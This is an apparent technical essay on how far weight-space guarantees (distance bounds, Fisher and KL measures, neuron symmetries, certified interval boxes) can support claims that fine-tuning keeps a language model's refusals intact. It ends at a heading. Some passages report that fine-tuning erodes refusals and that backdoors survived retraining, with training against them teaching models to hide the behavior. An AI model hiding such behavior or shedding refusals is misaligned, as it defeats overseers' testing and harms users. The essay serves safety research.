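# What Guarantees in Weight Space Can and Cannot Say About Model Behavior

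## Weights, behavior and the argument that links them

A neural network is a program that uses a long list of numbers, its weights, to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts those numbers. The large language models behind chatbots have billions of weights, far too many for anyone to predict what a model will do by reading them. Mathematicians can still prove things about the weights themselves, such as how far and in which direction a round of training moved them, or that they stayed inside a certain region. A proven statement like this is a weight-space guarantee. People who work on AI safety would like to use these guarantees to draw conclusions about what a model does, especially whether a model that refuses harmful requests will keep refusing them.

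Much of the demand for guarantees in weight space comes from model updates. Companies change their deployed models and keep the old names, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) explain that retesting everything after each change is often impractical because of computing cost, delay, and data that the company can no longer access. A proof that the update cannot have broken anything important would remove the need to retest. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can already describe its planned changes in advance and then make them without a new submission for each. The plan must include a method for validating the changes, so a bound on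 how far the weights move could be at most one part of it.

In the other common case, a developer publishes a model that refuses harmful requests, and another company trains a copy of it further on its own documents. That company can't automatically rely on the developer's tests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that even ordinary, harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a developer might one day certify a safe region of weights when it publishes a model, and make staying inside that region a term of use.

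### Weights, training and two measures of change

A complete setting of the weights, written θ, is one point in weight space, the space of all such settings. (The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts weights as one kind of parameter, but here the two words mean the same.) In a simple network, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a list of trainable numbers, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. In a language model, the last layer gives a probability for every possible next piece of text.

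The loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on its training examples. For language models it is usually −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the desired text, averaged over the examples. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists how fast the loss L changes with each weight, and a gradient step moves the weights a little way against it:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. As *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) explains, this is the direction that lowers the loss most per unit of straight-line distance in weight space.

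For example, suppose a toy model has one weight w and sees one prompt, a harmful request, which it refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). At w = 4.6 it refuses 99% of the time. Training it to refuse gives a gradient of about −0.01, so one step with η = 1 raises the weight to 4.61. Training it to comply instead gives a gradient of 0.99, so one step lowers the weight to 3.61 and the refusal rate to about 97%.

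Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a narrower set of data, changing its weights from θ to θ + Δθ. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a now very common variant that trains far fewer parameters. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction to it, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. In GPT-3, a matrix with 12,288 rows and columns holds about 151 million numbers, while a correction with r = 4 needs about 98,000. This limits the correction's rank to at most r but doesn't limit its size, since doubling B doubles the correction without changing its rank.

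Straight-line distance is one way to measure how much a model has changed. KL divergence is another, and it compares outputs. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outputs y,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)).

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Its value depends on the order in which the distributions are compared. If the toy model's refusal rate falls from 99% to 95%, the divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.041 nats, while the divergence of the old from the new is 0.025 nats.

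The Fisher information matrix F connects the two measures. It is the average of ∇log p(y|x, θ) ∇log p(y|x, θ)ᵀ over inputs x and over outputs y drawn from the model itself. For a small change d in the weights, as *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* sets out,

KL(θ + d‖θ) = ½ dᵀF d + terms of third order and higher.

The formula becomes less accurate as the change in weights grows. In the toy model, F is a single number, about 0.0099. If w drops by 0.2, the formula gives 0.00020 nats, close to the true value of 0.00023. If w drops by 1.65, enough to bring refusals down to 95%, it gives 0.013, about a third of the true 0.041.

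Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, define the harm that fine-tuning does to a safety skill as the loss of probability on ideal responses. If the original model was ideal, this loss equals the KL divergence between the old and new models, averaged over the prompts that test the skill. They also note that engineers devised trust regions, which cap the KL divergence during training, to keep training stable, but that people now often assume they protect against unsafe drift.

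### Outputs, behaviors and dispositions

An output is a single text that a model produces on one occasion. A behavior, here, is the pattern of outputs on stated inputs under stated sampling settings. The difference matters because a model's answers are partly random. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled many outputs per query and found that prompts that models nearly always refuse sometimes yield usable instructions on a later try.

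A disposition is what the model would do across a range of conditions, including ones nobody has tested. Kaplan uses the word for a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown. The philosophical usage is older, and its standard example is a glass. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, because fragility concerns what would happen if something struck it (*Dispositions*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006).

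Suppose a model refuses all of 1,000 harmful test prompts, with one output sampled for each. The outputs are on record, but the model's behavior has to be inferred from them. At 95% confidence, 1,000 refusals out of 1,000 support a failure rate below roughly 0.3% on prompts drawn from the same source, so a million such prompts could still produce about 3,000 failures. Jones and colleagues point out that test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed models handle billions a day. They close part of that gap by extrapolation. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, and their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. But the method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. The 1,000 refusals give no statistical bound for a new kind of request, such as one in another language or one made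 in the middle of a long task with tools.

### The form of a guarantee

Most guarantees in this field fit one template, which follows a definition by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues:

for all (or most) θ′ in R, the average of φ(θ′, x) over inputs x from D is at most δ.

R is a region of weight space that contains the original model. The specification φ scores the model on an input, where lower scores are better, and δ is the threshold. For example, a guarantee could be that, for every weight setting within distance 0.5 of the original, the model complies with at most 5% of harmful prompts drawn from a stated source. Each part of this guarantee limits what a reader can conclude from it.

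The region R can be too small to be useful. For example, a region that contains only the original model satisfies the definition but allows no updates. A larger region allows more training but is harder to certify. A model just outside R may also be safe, but the guarantee does not apply to it.

A statement about all of R holds even for weights in R that an attacker picked on purpose. If it is true only for most of R, it probably holds for weights drawn at random, but training does not draw at random, so the weights it produces may well be among the exceptions.

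An average over inputs can hide large increases in loss on a small share of them, as Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove with a two-line construction in *Beyond Average Safety*. An average rise in safety loss of at most 0.1 nats is compatible with no change on 95% of prompts and a rise of 2 nats on the other 5%, where the safe answer would be about seven times less likely. The average still limits the damage somewhat, because if no prompt improves, at most a tenth of them can have got worse by 1 nat or more. Whether that is tolerable depends on which prompts got worse.

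A sample may also represent D imperfectly. To account for this, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues subtract a margin of √(log(1/β)/(2N)) from the threshold, which gives confidence 1 − β for a score between 0 and 1 and N independently drawn test inputs. With 1,000 inputs and 99% confidence, the margin is about 0.048, so certifying a 5% failure rate would require a measured rate of 0.2% or less.

The specification is always just a score. If it counts every apology as a refusal, it will pass a model that apologizes and then answers. Broad scores can also hide changes in behavior. In a preliminary run across seven dimensions of alignment, Kaplan found that fine-tuning had clearly shifted two of them while the overall score stayed the same. The threshold cannot be stricter than the original model's score, because the original model lies in R. Even a δ of 5% permits 5,000 failures in 100,000 requests.

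### The argument and its converse

The reasoning that leads from such a guarantee to a claim about safety has three premises.

- Premise 1: training moved the weights only within R.
- Premise 2: within R, outputs on D change little.
- Premise 3: outputs on D settle the disposition.
- Conclusion: training preserved the disposition.

The argument is valid, so any objection must be to a premise. Premise 1 is usually easier to establish. Anyone with both sets of weights can check it by subtracting one from the other, and a developer can enforce it by moving the weights back into R whenever a step takes them outside. Premise 2 depends on the theorems, and later sections examine how well they support it, including for updates that come with a certificate. When the KL divergence on a prompt is at most ε, Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability of any given kind of answer changes by at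 most √(ε/2). For example, if the bound is 0.0002 nats, the refusal rate on that prompt changes by at most one percentage point.

Premise 3 is not about weights, and making the other two premises more precise does not establish it. A defender could weaken it to say that outputs on D settle the disposition only of models inside R, which started as the same model and have not moved far from it. This version is more plausible, but it can still fail. For example, the toy model could have a second weight v and refuse with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(w + vt))), where t is a feature of the prompt that equals 0 in every test and 10 in some untested prompts. If training leaves w at 4.6 and moves v from 0 to −0.6, the KL divergence on D is exactly zero, but refusals on the untested prompts with t = 10 fall from 99% to about 20%. A smaller R would rule this case out, but how small it has to be depends on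 the values of t in prompts that D leaves out.

Something similar happens in real models. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice of which a varying share was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, up to a harmful share of three-quarters. With reasoning off, the same weights gave answers that shifted steadily with the harmful share. Philosophers disagree about how to describe a similar case, a fragile glass packed so thickly that it does not break when struck. Many hold that the packing masks the fragility without removing it, while others reply that the packed glass is only disposed to break when struck *without* the packing. The dispute matters little for a safety claim that states its conditions, including whether reasoning is on.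 Kaplan's evidence comes from two small models that were deliberately damaged, so it leaves open how often routine updates cause changes that show only when reasoning is off.

*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that tests of a model's outputs are not enough to establish its dispositions. It cites experiments from 2024 in which backdoors, meaning hidden behaviors that wait for a trigger, survived several kinds of further training, and in which training against them could teach a model to hide the behavior. Asking the model what it would do in untested cases doesn't help much either. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24 on the paper's measure). So premise 3 looks false as a general rule. It may hold for a particular disposition and a well-chosen D, but each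 such case needs its own argument.

People also infer different behavior from distant weights, but that inference needs its own support. If models with nearby weights behave alike, then models that behave differently must have distant weights, but models with distant weights may still behave alike. Rules based on the size of a modification rely on a similar inference. According to Technology's Legal Edge, in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission will generally presume that a modification changes a model significantly if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and will otherwise judge case by case. Compute is not weight distance, but it serves the same purpose here because an outsider can check it instead of checking how the model's behavior changed.

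## Why distance between weights is not distance between behaviors

Premise 2 of that argument was that outputs change little as long as the weights stay inside a region R. The easiest region to enforce is a ball, which contains every weight setting within some straight-line distance of the original model. But a model's distance from the original doesn't reliably indicate whether it is safe, because a very small change in weights can change behavior a lot, and two models whose weights are far apart can give the same output on every input.

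### Distant weights that compute the same function

A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves every output unchanged, and neural networks have many of them. The simplest is reordering the neurons in a layer. If two neurons swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same numbers in a different order. Suppose part of a network computes W₂φ(W₁x + b₁), where φ acts on each neuron separately. For any matrix P that only reorders entries, replacing W₁, b₁ and W₂ with PW₁, Pb₁ and W₂Pᵀ gives the same result. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000! orderings, a number with 2,568 digits. The reordered copies can also be far apart. If the weights look random and the reordering moves every neuron, the distance from W₁ to PW₁ is about √2 times the length of W₁, which is also the typical distance between two unrelated matrices of that length.

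Rescaling is another symmetry. Many networks use the function relu(z) = max(0, z), which satisfies relu(cz) = c·relu(z) for every positive c. An engineer can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing any output. Take a network with a single neuron:

f(x) = a·relu(wx).

The settings (w, a) = (1, 1) and (1000, 0.001) compute the same function, even though they are about 999 apart. The same small change in weights also affects them very differently. Subtracting 0.001 from a lowers the output of the first by 0.1% and sets the output of the second to zero.

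They also respond differently to training. Suppose that the desired output at x = 1 is 0.9, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.01. One gradient step moves the first model's output from 1 to 0.998. For the second model, the gradient with respect to a is 0.1 × 1000 = 100, so a falls by 1 and the output drops from 1 to about −999. If a disposition includes how a model responds to further training, then even perfect agreement on all inputs does not settle it. An imbalance this extreme is unlikely to arise by itself, but anyone who holds the weights can create it on purpose. (The same trick changes how sharply the loss curves around a model, which causes trouble for arguments from flatness.)

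*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) catalogs the symmetries of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer contains attention heads, which score how strongly each position in a text should draw on every other. These scores depend on two matrices, W_Q and W_K, only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves that product unchanged, because M and M⁻¹ cancel. (Models that encode position by rotating vectors between these two matrices allow fewer choices of M.) Each head has a second pair of matrices that can be changed in the same way. The order of the heads is also arbitrary, because the layer adds their outputs.

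Most language models use smoother functions than ReLU. For GELU, a common one, Theus and colleagues list reordering neurons as the only symmetry. But the feed-forward layers of Llama and similar models multiply two signals together, and only one of them passes through a nonlinear function. Scaling up the weights that produce the other signal and scaling down the next matrix to match leaves every output unchanged, so the one-neuron example has an exact counterpart in these models. In LoRA, multiplying B by 10 and dividing A by 10 leaves the correction BA unchanged, so a distance between LoRA updates means little unless it compares the products.

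Fine-tuning usually does not shuffle neurons, so symmetries are less of a problem when comparing a model with its own fine-tuned copy than when comparing models trained separately. In the one-neuron example, gradient descent with very small steps keeps w² − a² constant, so it cannot move the model along the curve of equivalent settings. But many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. If the loss keeps the product wa near 1, weight decay slowly moves the model a long way, from (1000, 0.001) toward (1, 1), while the output hardly changes.

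Separately trained models can also be far apart in weight space and still give very similar outputs. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compares 50 transformers trained on a problem from number theory. Pairs of these models agreed on 99.2% of test predictions on average, and every pair agreed on at least 98.8%, even though there were large loss barriers between them. Accurate models have to agree on most questions that have one right answer, so this agreement is weaker evidence about open-ended behavior such as refusing a request.

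### Similar functions without similar weights

Even when two models compute nearly the same function, the second may have no equivalent weight setting close to the first, so accounting for symmetries is not enough. Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender (2018) proved this in *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks*. Their theorem holds for practically every nonlinear activation function in use, provided that the network has at least two layers and at least three neurons in the first. It gives a sequence of functions that shrink to zero everywhere on a bounded set of inputs, while the weights in any setting that computes them grow without limit.

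Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks*, give a concrete case with two neurons:

g(x₁, x₂) = k·relu(kx₁) − k·relu(kx₁ − x₂/k²).

The two terms nearly cancel. With k = 1000 and inputs between −1 and 1, the output never exceeds 0.001 in size. But in a very thin strip only the first neuron is active, and there the slope is one million. A two-neuron network without bias terms can reach that slope only if at least one weight is 707 or more in size. A network whose weights are all zero always outputs zero, so it differs from g by at most 0.001, yet every weight setting that computes g is at least 707 away from the all-zero setting.

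A function with a slope of one million is arguably not close to zero, so Berner and colleagues also tried a stricter measure of closeness that compares slopes. Even under this measure, a small change in the function can still require a large change in the weights. For example, a neuron with incoming weights (5, 0) and outgoing weight 0 contributes nothing. The function 0.001·relu(x₂) is close to zero in both value and slope, but to compute it, this neuron must respond only to x₂, so its first incoming weight has to fall from 5 to 0. Neurons that duplicate or cancel one another cause similar failures.

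With those cases excluded, Berner and colleagues prove that similar functions can be given nearby weights in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. If the slopes of two functions differ by at most s, the second function has a weight setting in which every weight is within 4√s of the corresponding weight in the first. At s = 0.01, that limit is 0.4. The theorem guarantees only that such a setting exists, so an actual second model could have its neurons in another order and its weights far from the first model's. They leave open whether the result extends to deeper networks.

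If a developer certifies a region of weight space around model A, the certificate does not cover model B just because B gives almost the same outputs as A. To apply it to B, someone would have to find a weight setting equivalent to B inside the region, and there may be none.

### Nearby weights that compute different functions

A small enough change in a model's weights has only a small effect on its outputs. Petersen and colleagues prove that the map from weights to functions is continuous, so for any limit on the change in output over a bounded set of inputs, there is some distance from the original weights within which the limit holds, though that distance can be very short.

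*Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) contains an explicit bound. It covers networks with inputs between 0 and 1, weights between −1 and 1, and L hidden layers. If p₀ is the number of inputs, p₁ to p_L are the layer widths, and no weight changes by more than Δ, then the output changes by at most

Δ · (L + 1) · (p₀ + 1)(p₁ + 1)…(p_L + 1).

For a small network with 10 inputs and three hidden layers of 100 neurons, the factor multiplying Δ is about 45 million. To guarantee that the output moves by no more than 0.01, every weight would have to stay within about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its original value. Standard 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1 are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so rounding alone could move a weight further than that.

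Bounds like this look extremely pessimistic even when the proof is careful, because some networks are about this sensitive to changes in their weights. If every weight and every input in this network equals 1, lowering all the weights by a tiny Δ lowers the output by about 40 million times Δ. A much better bound therefore has to use facts about the particular network beyond its widths and the range of its weights.

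Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020), in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*, use the size of each change relative to the layer it affects. Their starting point is a function that multiplies its input by two numbers, f(x) = abx. If a and b each grow by 1%, the output grows by 1.01² − 1, or 2.01%. For a plain stack of L layers with weight matrices W₁ to W_L, they prove that the relative change in output is at most

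(κ²β/α)^L · [(1 + r₁)(1 + r₂)…(1 + r_L) − 1],

where r_k is the length of the change to W_k divided by the length of W_k itself. The numbers α and β are the smallest and largest factors by which the nonlinear function can change the length of a signal. The number κ limits how unevenly the matrices, and the changes to them, stretch different directions, with κ = 1 meaning perfectly even.

Under the generous assumption that κ²β/α equals 1, a 1% change in each of 80 layers allows a relative output change of up to 1.01⁸⁰ − 1, or about 122%. If κ²β/α were 1.1, the same formula would allow a change about 2,500 times the size of the original output. ReLU does not meet the theorem's conditions because it turns some nonzero signals into zero. Bernstein and colleagues only model it, by setting α and β to one half. The theorem also does not apply directly to language models, because their layers add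 their results to a running sum.

The 122% is best read as an illustration of how changes compound. It is exact for the product of 80 numbers if each grows by 1%. If each instead rises or falls by 1% at random, the product typically changes by only about 9%. Training pushes every layer in a direction that lowers the same loss, so its changes are not random in this way. Bernstein and colleagues tested for compounding in networks that classify handwritten digits, moving all layers along their gradients by the same relative amount. In a 16-layer network, the loss and the gradient changed roughly exponentially with the size of the move, while the changes in a two-layer network were much milder.

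### Lazy training

Depth multiplies small changes, while width adds them up. Consider a network with one hidden layer of n = 1,000,000 neurons and the single input x = 1:

f = (1/√n) · Σ aᵢ relu(wᵢx).

Each wᵢ comes from a standard normal distribution, each aᵢ is 1 or −1 at random, and the factor 1/√n keeps the initial output at a size of about 1. Suppose training adjusts only the aᵢ, following the gradient until the output rises by 1. Each aᵢ then moves by 0.002·relu(wᵢ). The vector of all the aᵢ has length 1,000 and moves about 1.4, or 0.14% of its length, yet the output changes by more than its typical starting size. With 100 million neurons, the vector would still move about 1.4, but that would be only 0.014% of its length. A move of the same length in a random direction would typically change the output of the million-neuron network by about 0.001.

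Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) worked out the theory of such networks in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. The neural tangent kernel records, for each pair of inputs, how much a gradient step on one would change the output on the other. They proved that for fully connected networks with smooth nonlinear functions, the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. Each hidden neuron's activity changes less as the layers get wider, but the combined change across neurons stays significant.

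Width is not essential, as Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. Suppose that a model's output is α·h(θ), with a large constant α. To change the output by 1, training only has to change h by 1/α. For models whose output starts at zero, Chizat and colleagues prove that over a fixed training time the weights move a distance proportional to 1/α at most, even though the output can change completely. They call this lazy training. Throughout such training, the model stays close to its linear approximation,

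f(θ + Δθ) ≈ f(θ) + ∇f(θ)·Δθ.

Whether real models train this way depends on the kind of training. Chizat and colleagues found that standard image-recognition networks performed worse when forced into the lazy regime, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) reports that networks in practice often operate far from it. Fine-tuning seems to be closer. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) places fine-tuning in the linear regime when a penalty keeps the weights near their starting point. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's tangent kernel changes mostly in size during fine-tuning, while its direction remains stable.

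Staying near the original weights may make changes in output easier to predict without making them small. In the linear regime, the change on a given prompt is roughly the inner product of the weight change with the gradient for that prompt. Ruling out a large change therefore requires knowing that gradient for every prompt that matters, including prompts nobody has thought to test.

### Small edits to language models

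A small intervention can have a large effect on a language model, although "small" has several meanings here. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7.6 billion weights, by adjusting only 13 numbers (26 bytes). Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers raised its accuracy on a set of school math problems from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same 13 numbers on worked solutions reached only 83%. In a separate run on harder training problems, adjusting 13 numbers raised the average score across six math benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1, about two-thirds of the gain from training all the weights.

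Each of the 13 numbers multiplies a fixed random pattern rather than setting a single weight, and many matrices in the model share the same numbers, so a great many weights move at once. The experiment therefore limits how many directions training needs, but not how far the weights moved. Morris and colleagues also note that the Qwen models may have seen similar problems during their original training. If so, the update may have brought out an ability the model already had. That would not be reassuring for safety, because a model that refuses to give dangerous instructions may still be able to give them.

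In other cases, changing a single weight can severely damage a model. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight of Llama-7B to zero, and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, and a value of 6 corresponds to choosing among six equally likely options. Given the words "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9%. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than the critical one, moved the model farther in weight space but raised perplexity only to 6.08.

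The critical weight sits in an early layer, where it produces an extremely large internal signal that later layers carry forward unchanged. Size alone does not identify such weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that removing weights at the positions Yu and colleagues had published made all five tested models collapse. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Removing the largest weights in five other models had no measurable effect. The measured damage also depended on the test, since the same collapse in OLMo-7B lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice science test only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

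The effect of training can depend just as strongly on which weights it changes. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B, its accuracy on the science test fell from 61% to 26%, roughly the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same type of layer raised accuracy to 64%.

A broken model is at least easy to notice. Targeted edits can change a model's abilities while leaving it working. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had the AI model GPT-6 Astra edit the weights of smaller models directly, without gradients. For each edit, it could study the smaller model through 50 requests for outputs or internal measurements. Three independent attempts to improve the math of Qwen3.5-0.8B all changed the same matrix:

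| Weights changed | Gain on held-out math problems (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1,023 | 29.45 |
| 1,037,572 | 5.00 |
| 1,981,083 | 27.30 |

The number of edited weights did not predict the effect. The edit of 1,023 weights also had effects beyond math, raising the score on an instruction-following test by 12 points and on a science test by 20. Three attempts are too few to establish a general relationship, and the small model had an unusual weakness. Hu and colleagues note that in the study that introduced the method, this model's gains came mainly from ending loops that kept it from finishing its answers. On the stronger Qwen3.5-9B, which already solved 97.7% of the math problems, the edit they tested lowered the score slightly.

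The number of changed weights does not determine how far a model moves, either. Changing 1,000 weights by 0.1 each moves a model by about 3.2, while changing a million weights by 0.001 each moves it by 1. A rule that limits only how many weights someone may change therefore limits neither the distance nor the effect. The experiments in this group leave no reason to assume that a small edit has a small effect, though they measured general abilities and not how easily small edits remove refusals.

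### What better norms repair

Under straight-line distance, a change of 0.001 counts as equally large wherever it occurs. Other norms (ways of measuring the size of a change) also depend on the rest of the network. The table applies three measures to the one-neuron example at x = 1. The Fisher-weighted length of a change d is √(dᵀFd), where F is the Fisher information matrix at the starting point, calculated by treating f as the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1.

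| Change | Straight-line distance | Largest relative change in a weight | Fisher-weighted length | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 0.001 from a at (1, 1) | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Subtract 0.001 from a at (1000, 0.001) | 0.001 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Move from (1, 1) to (1000, 0.001) | 999 | 99,900% | 998 | 0 |

Relative change correctly separates the first two rows. But people usually calculate it for a whole layer, as Bernstein and colleagues do, and then it can be small even when the output changes a lot. Suppose one layer contains both neurons, (1, 1) and (1000, 0.001), so that the output for positive x is 2x. The outgoing weights are 1 and 0.001. Subtracting 0.001 from the second weight changes the outgoing layer by only 0.1% but halves the output.

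The spectral norm of a change to a matrix is the most that the change can add to the layer's output per unit of input length, so it is better suited than straight-line distance to comparing different kinds of update. Suppose a change to a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a straight-line length of 1. Its spectral norm is about 0.03 if the change is spread evenly over all directions, but at least 0.5 if it is a LoRA correction of rank 4. The two updates are equally far from the original, yet the LoRA correction can disturb the layer's output at least about 16 times as much. A spectral bound on one layer holds for every input of a given length, tested or not. However, a bound on the model's final output still has to combine the bounds for the separate layers, and these compound.

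Under either norm, the distance between a model and a copy with its neurons reordered can be greater than zero, even though they are the same model, so researchers often align neurons before comparing networks. To handle rescaling, Bernstein and colleagues mention a norm based on the products of weights along each path through the network. In the one-neuron example, that product is wa, which equals 1 in both settings, so the distance falls from 999 to 0. Bernstein and colleagues caution that a norm chosen this way may still not suit the problem.

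Fisher weighting comes closest to measuring behavior, because it is built from the model's output probabilities. A tiny step along a symmetry changes no output, and its Fisher-weighted length is correctly zero. But the measure is reliable only near the starting point. In the last row of the table, it gives a length of 998 for a move that changes no output. It can also be too low for large changes, as in the earlier toy model. Bernstein and colleagues add that the full matrix is too large to write down for a modern network. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would have 49 billion billion entries, so any practical version is an approximation.

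Fisher weighting also depends on the inputs used to calculate it. In the earlier toy model with two weights, the weight v affected refusals only through a feature t, which was 0 in every test prompt. All entries for v in the Fisher matrix for those prompts are therefore zero, so a Fisher-weighted limit would allow v to change by any amount. A cruder straight-line limit of 0.1 would have done better here, keeping the refusal rate above 97% on the untested prompts with t = 10.

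## Regions of weight space certified to keep a property

None of the distances discussed so far has a threshold below which every update is safe. Another approach is to start from the property a developer wants to keep and search for a region of weight space where every setting has it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call such a region a locally invariant domain. It is a connected region R in which every weight setting satisfies the template from the first section, so the average score φ is always at most δ.

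Ideally the region would contain every safe weight setting, but that set has an irregular shape that nobody can compute for a realistic network. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore mostly use boxes, which give each weight its own lower and upper limit and include every combination within those limits.

### Interval bounds over weights

Certifying a box means bounding the outputs of infinitely many networks. Interval bound propagation does this by replacing each number in the calculation with a lower and an upper limit. For example, suppose the network is w₂·relu(w₁x) with original weights (1, 2) and input x = 1, and the box lets each weight vary by up to 0.1. Then w₁x lies in [0.9, 1.1], and relu doesn't change it because it is positive. Multiplying by w₂, which lies in [1.9, 2.1], gives outputs between 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 and 1.1 × 2.1 = 2.31. If the specification requires an output between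 1.7 and 2.4 at this input, every network in the box meets it.

For whole matrices, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a faster rule based on the center and radius of each interval. If two intervals have centers a and b and radii r and s, the rule gives their product the center ab and the radius |a|s + r|b| + rs. In the example, the result is 2 ± 0.31, or [1.69, 2.31], which is slightly wider than the true range but still contains it. Bounding all the outputs this way takes at most four times as much computation as running the network once.

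A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. To certify its answer on one input, the method compares the lowest score the correct class can get from any weight setting in the box with the highest score any other class can get. If the correct class's lowest score is higher, no weight setting in the box can change the answer. The certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that pass this check. Unlike an average loss, the check runs on one input at a time, so the developer also learns which test inputs stay correctly classified under every update in the box.

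An input can fail the check even though every model in the box handles it correctly. Suppose that the output above is the score for refusing a request, and that a third weight v in [1.5, 1.7] gives the score for complying, v·relu(w₁x). At x = 1 the lowest refusal score is 1.71 and the highest compliance score is 1.87, so the check fails. But the refusal score is 1.71 only when w₁ = 0.9, and the compliance score is 1.87 only when w₁ = 1.1, so no single model produces both. In every model in the box, the refusal score exceeds the compliance score by (w₂ − v)w₁, which is at least 0.18. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, call methods like this sound but incomplete, meaning that everything they certify is true but they fail to certify some true things.

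### Finding a large box and staying inside it

The search for a large box uses a standard technique for optimization under a constraint. It works with the quantity

size(α) + λ · (δ − φ_worst(α)),

where α lists the limits of the box and φ_worst is the average worst-case score on the test inputs. The algorithm alternates between two moves. It adjusts α to increase the whole expression, which tends to widen the box, and it raises the penalty λ whenever φ_worst exceeds δ, which eventually pushes the box back. Accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the search uses the probability of the correct class in its place. The search can also end on a box that slightly violates the constraint. For this reason Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues run a separate check on the finished box, this time with true accuracy.

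The largest box is not always the most useful. A weight that feeds a permanently inactive neuron can vary freely, which enlarges the box without helping the model learn. In one run the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task had appeared early. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues now save several boxes during the search and pick one when the update arrives, for example the one closest to the proposed weights.

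Enforcing the certificate is simple. If training proposes the weights (1.3, 2.05) for the two-weight network, the developer moves w₁ back to 1.1, leaves w₂ alone, and gets an output of 2.255. This correction works with any training method. To protect several earlier tasks, the developer keeps the weights in the overlap of their boxes. However, a box excludes many acceptable models. For example, the setting (0.5, 4) computes exactly the same function as the original (1, 2) but lies far outside the box.

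So far the certificate covers only the test inputs, while the definition concerns the whole distribution D. The Hoeffding margin from the first section, about 0.048 for 1,000 inputs and 99% confidence, extends the certificate to D. It covers all the models in the box at once, because the interval method gives each input a single worst-case score and the margin applies to the average of those scores. If the score has no upper limit, as with a loss, the developer can cap it or use Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only a finite, known variance but gives a much larger margin. For a score between 0 and 1, with the same number of inputs and confidence level, the Chebyshev margin could be as large as 0.16.

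The margin is also valid only if the test inputs played no part in choosing the box. If a developer uses the same 1,000 inputs to pick the best of ten boxes, a simple correction raises the margin to 0.059. Tuning the box on those inputs would require a stronger correction. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ask for held-out inputs in their text, but the pseudocode for their continual-learning experiments passes one dataset to both training and the box search. If they also computed the certificates on that dataset, the margin would not apply to those certificates.

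### The predecessor, InterContiNet

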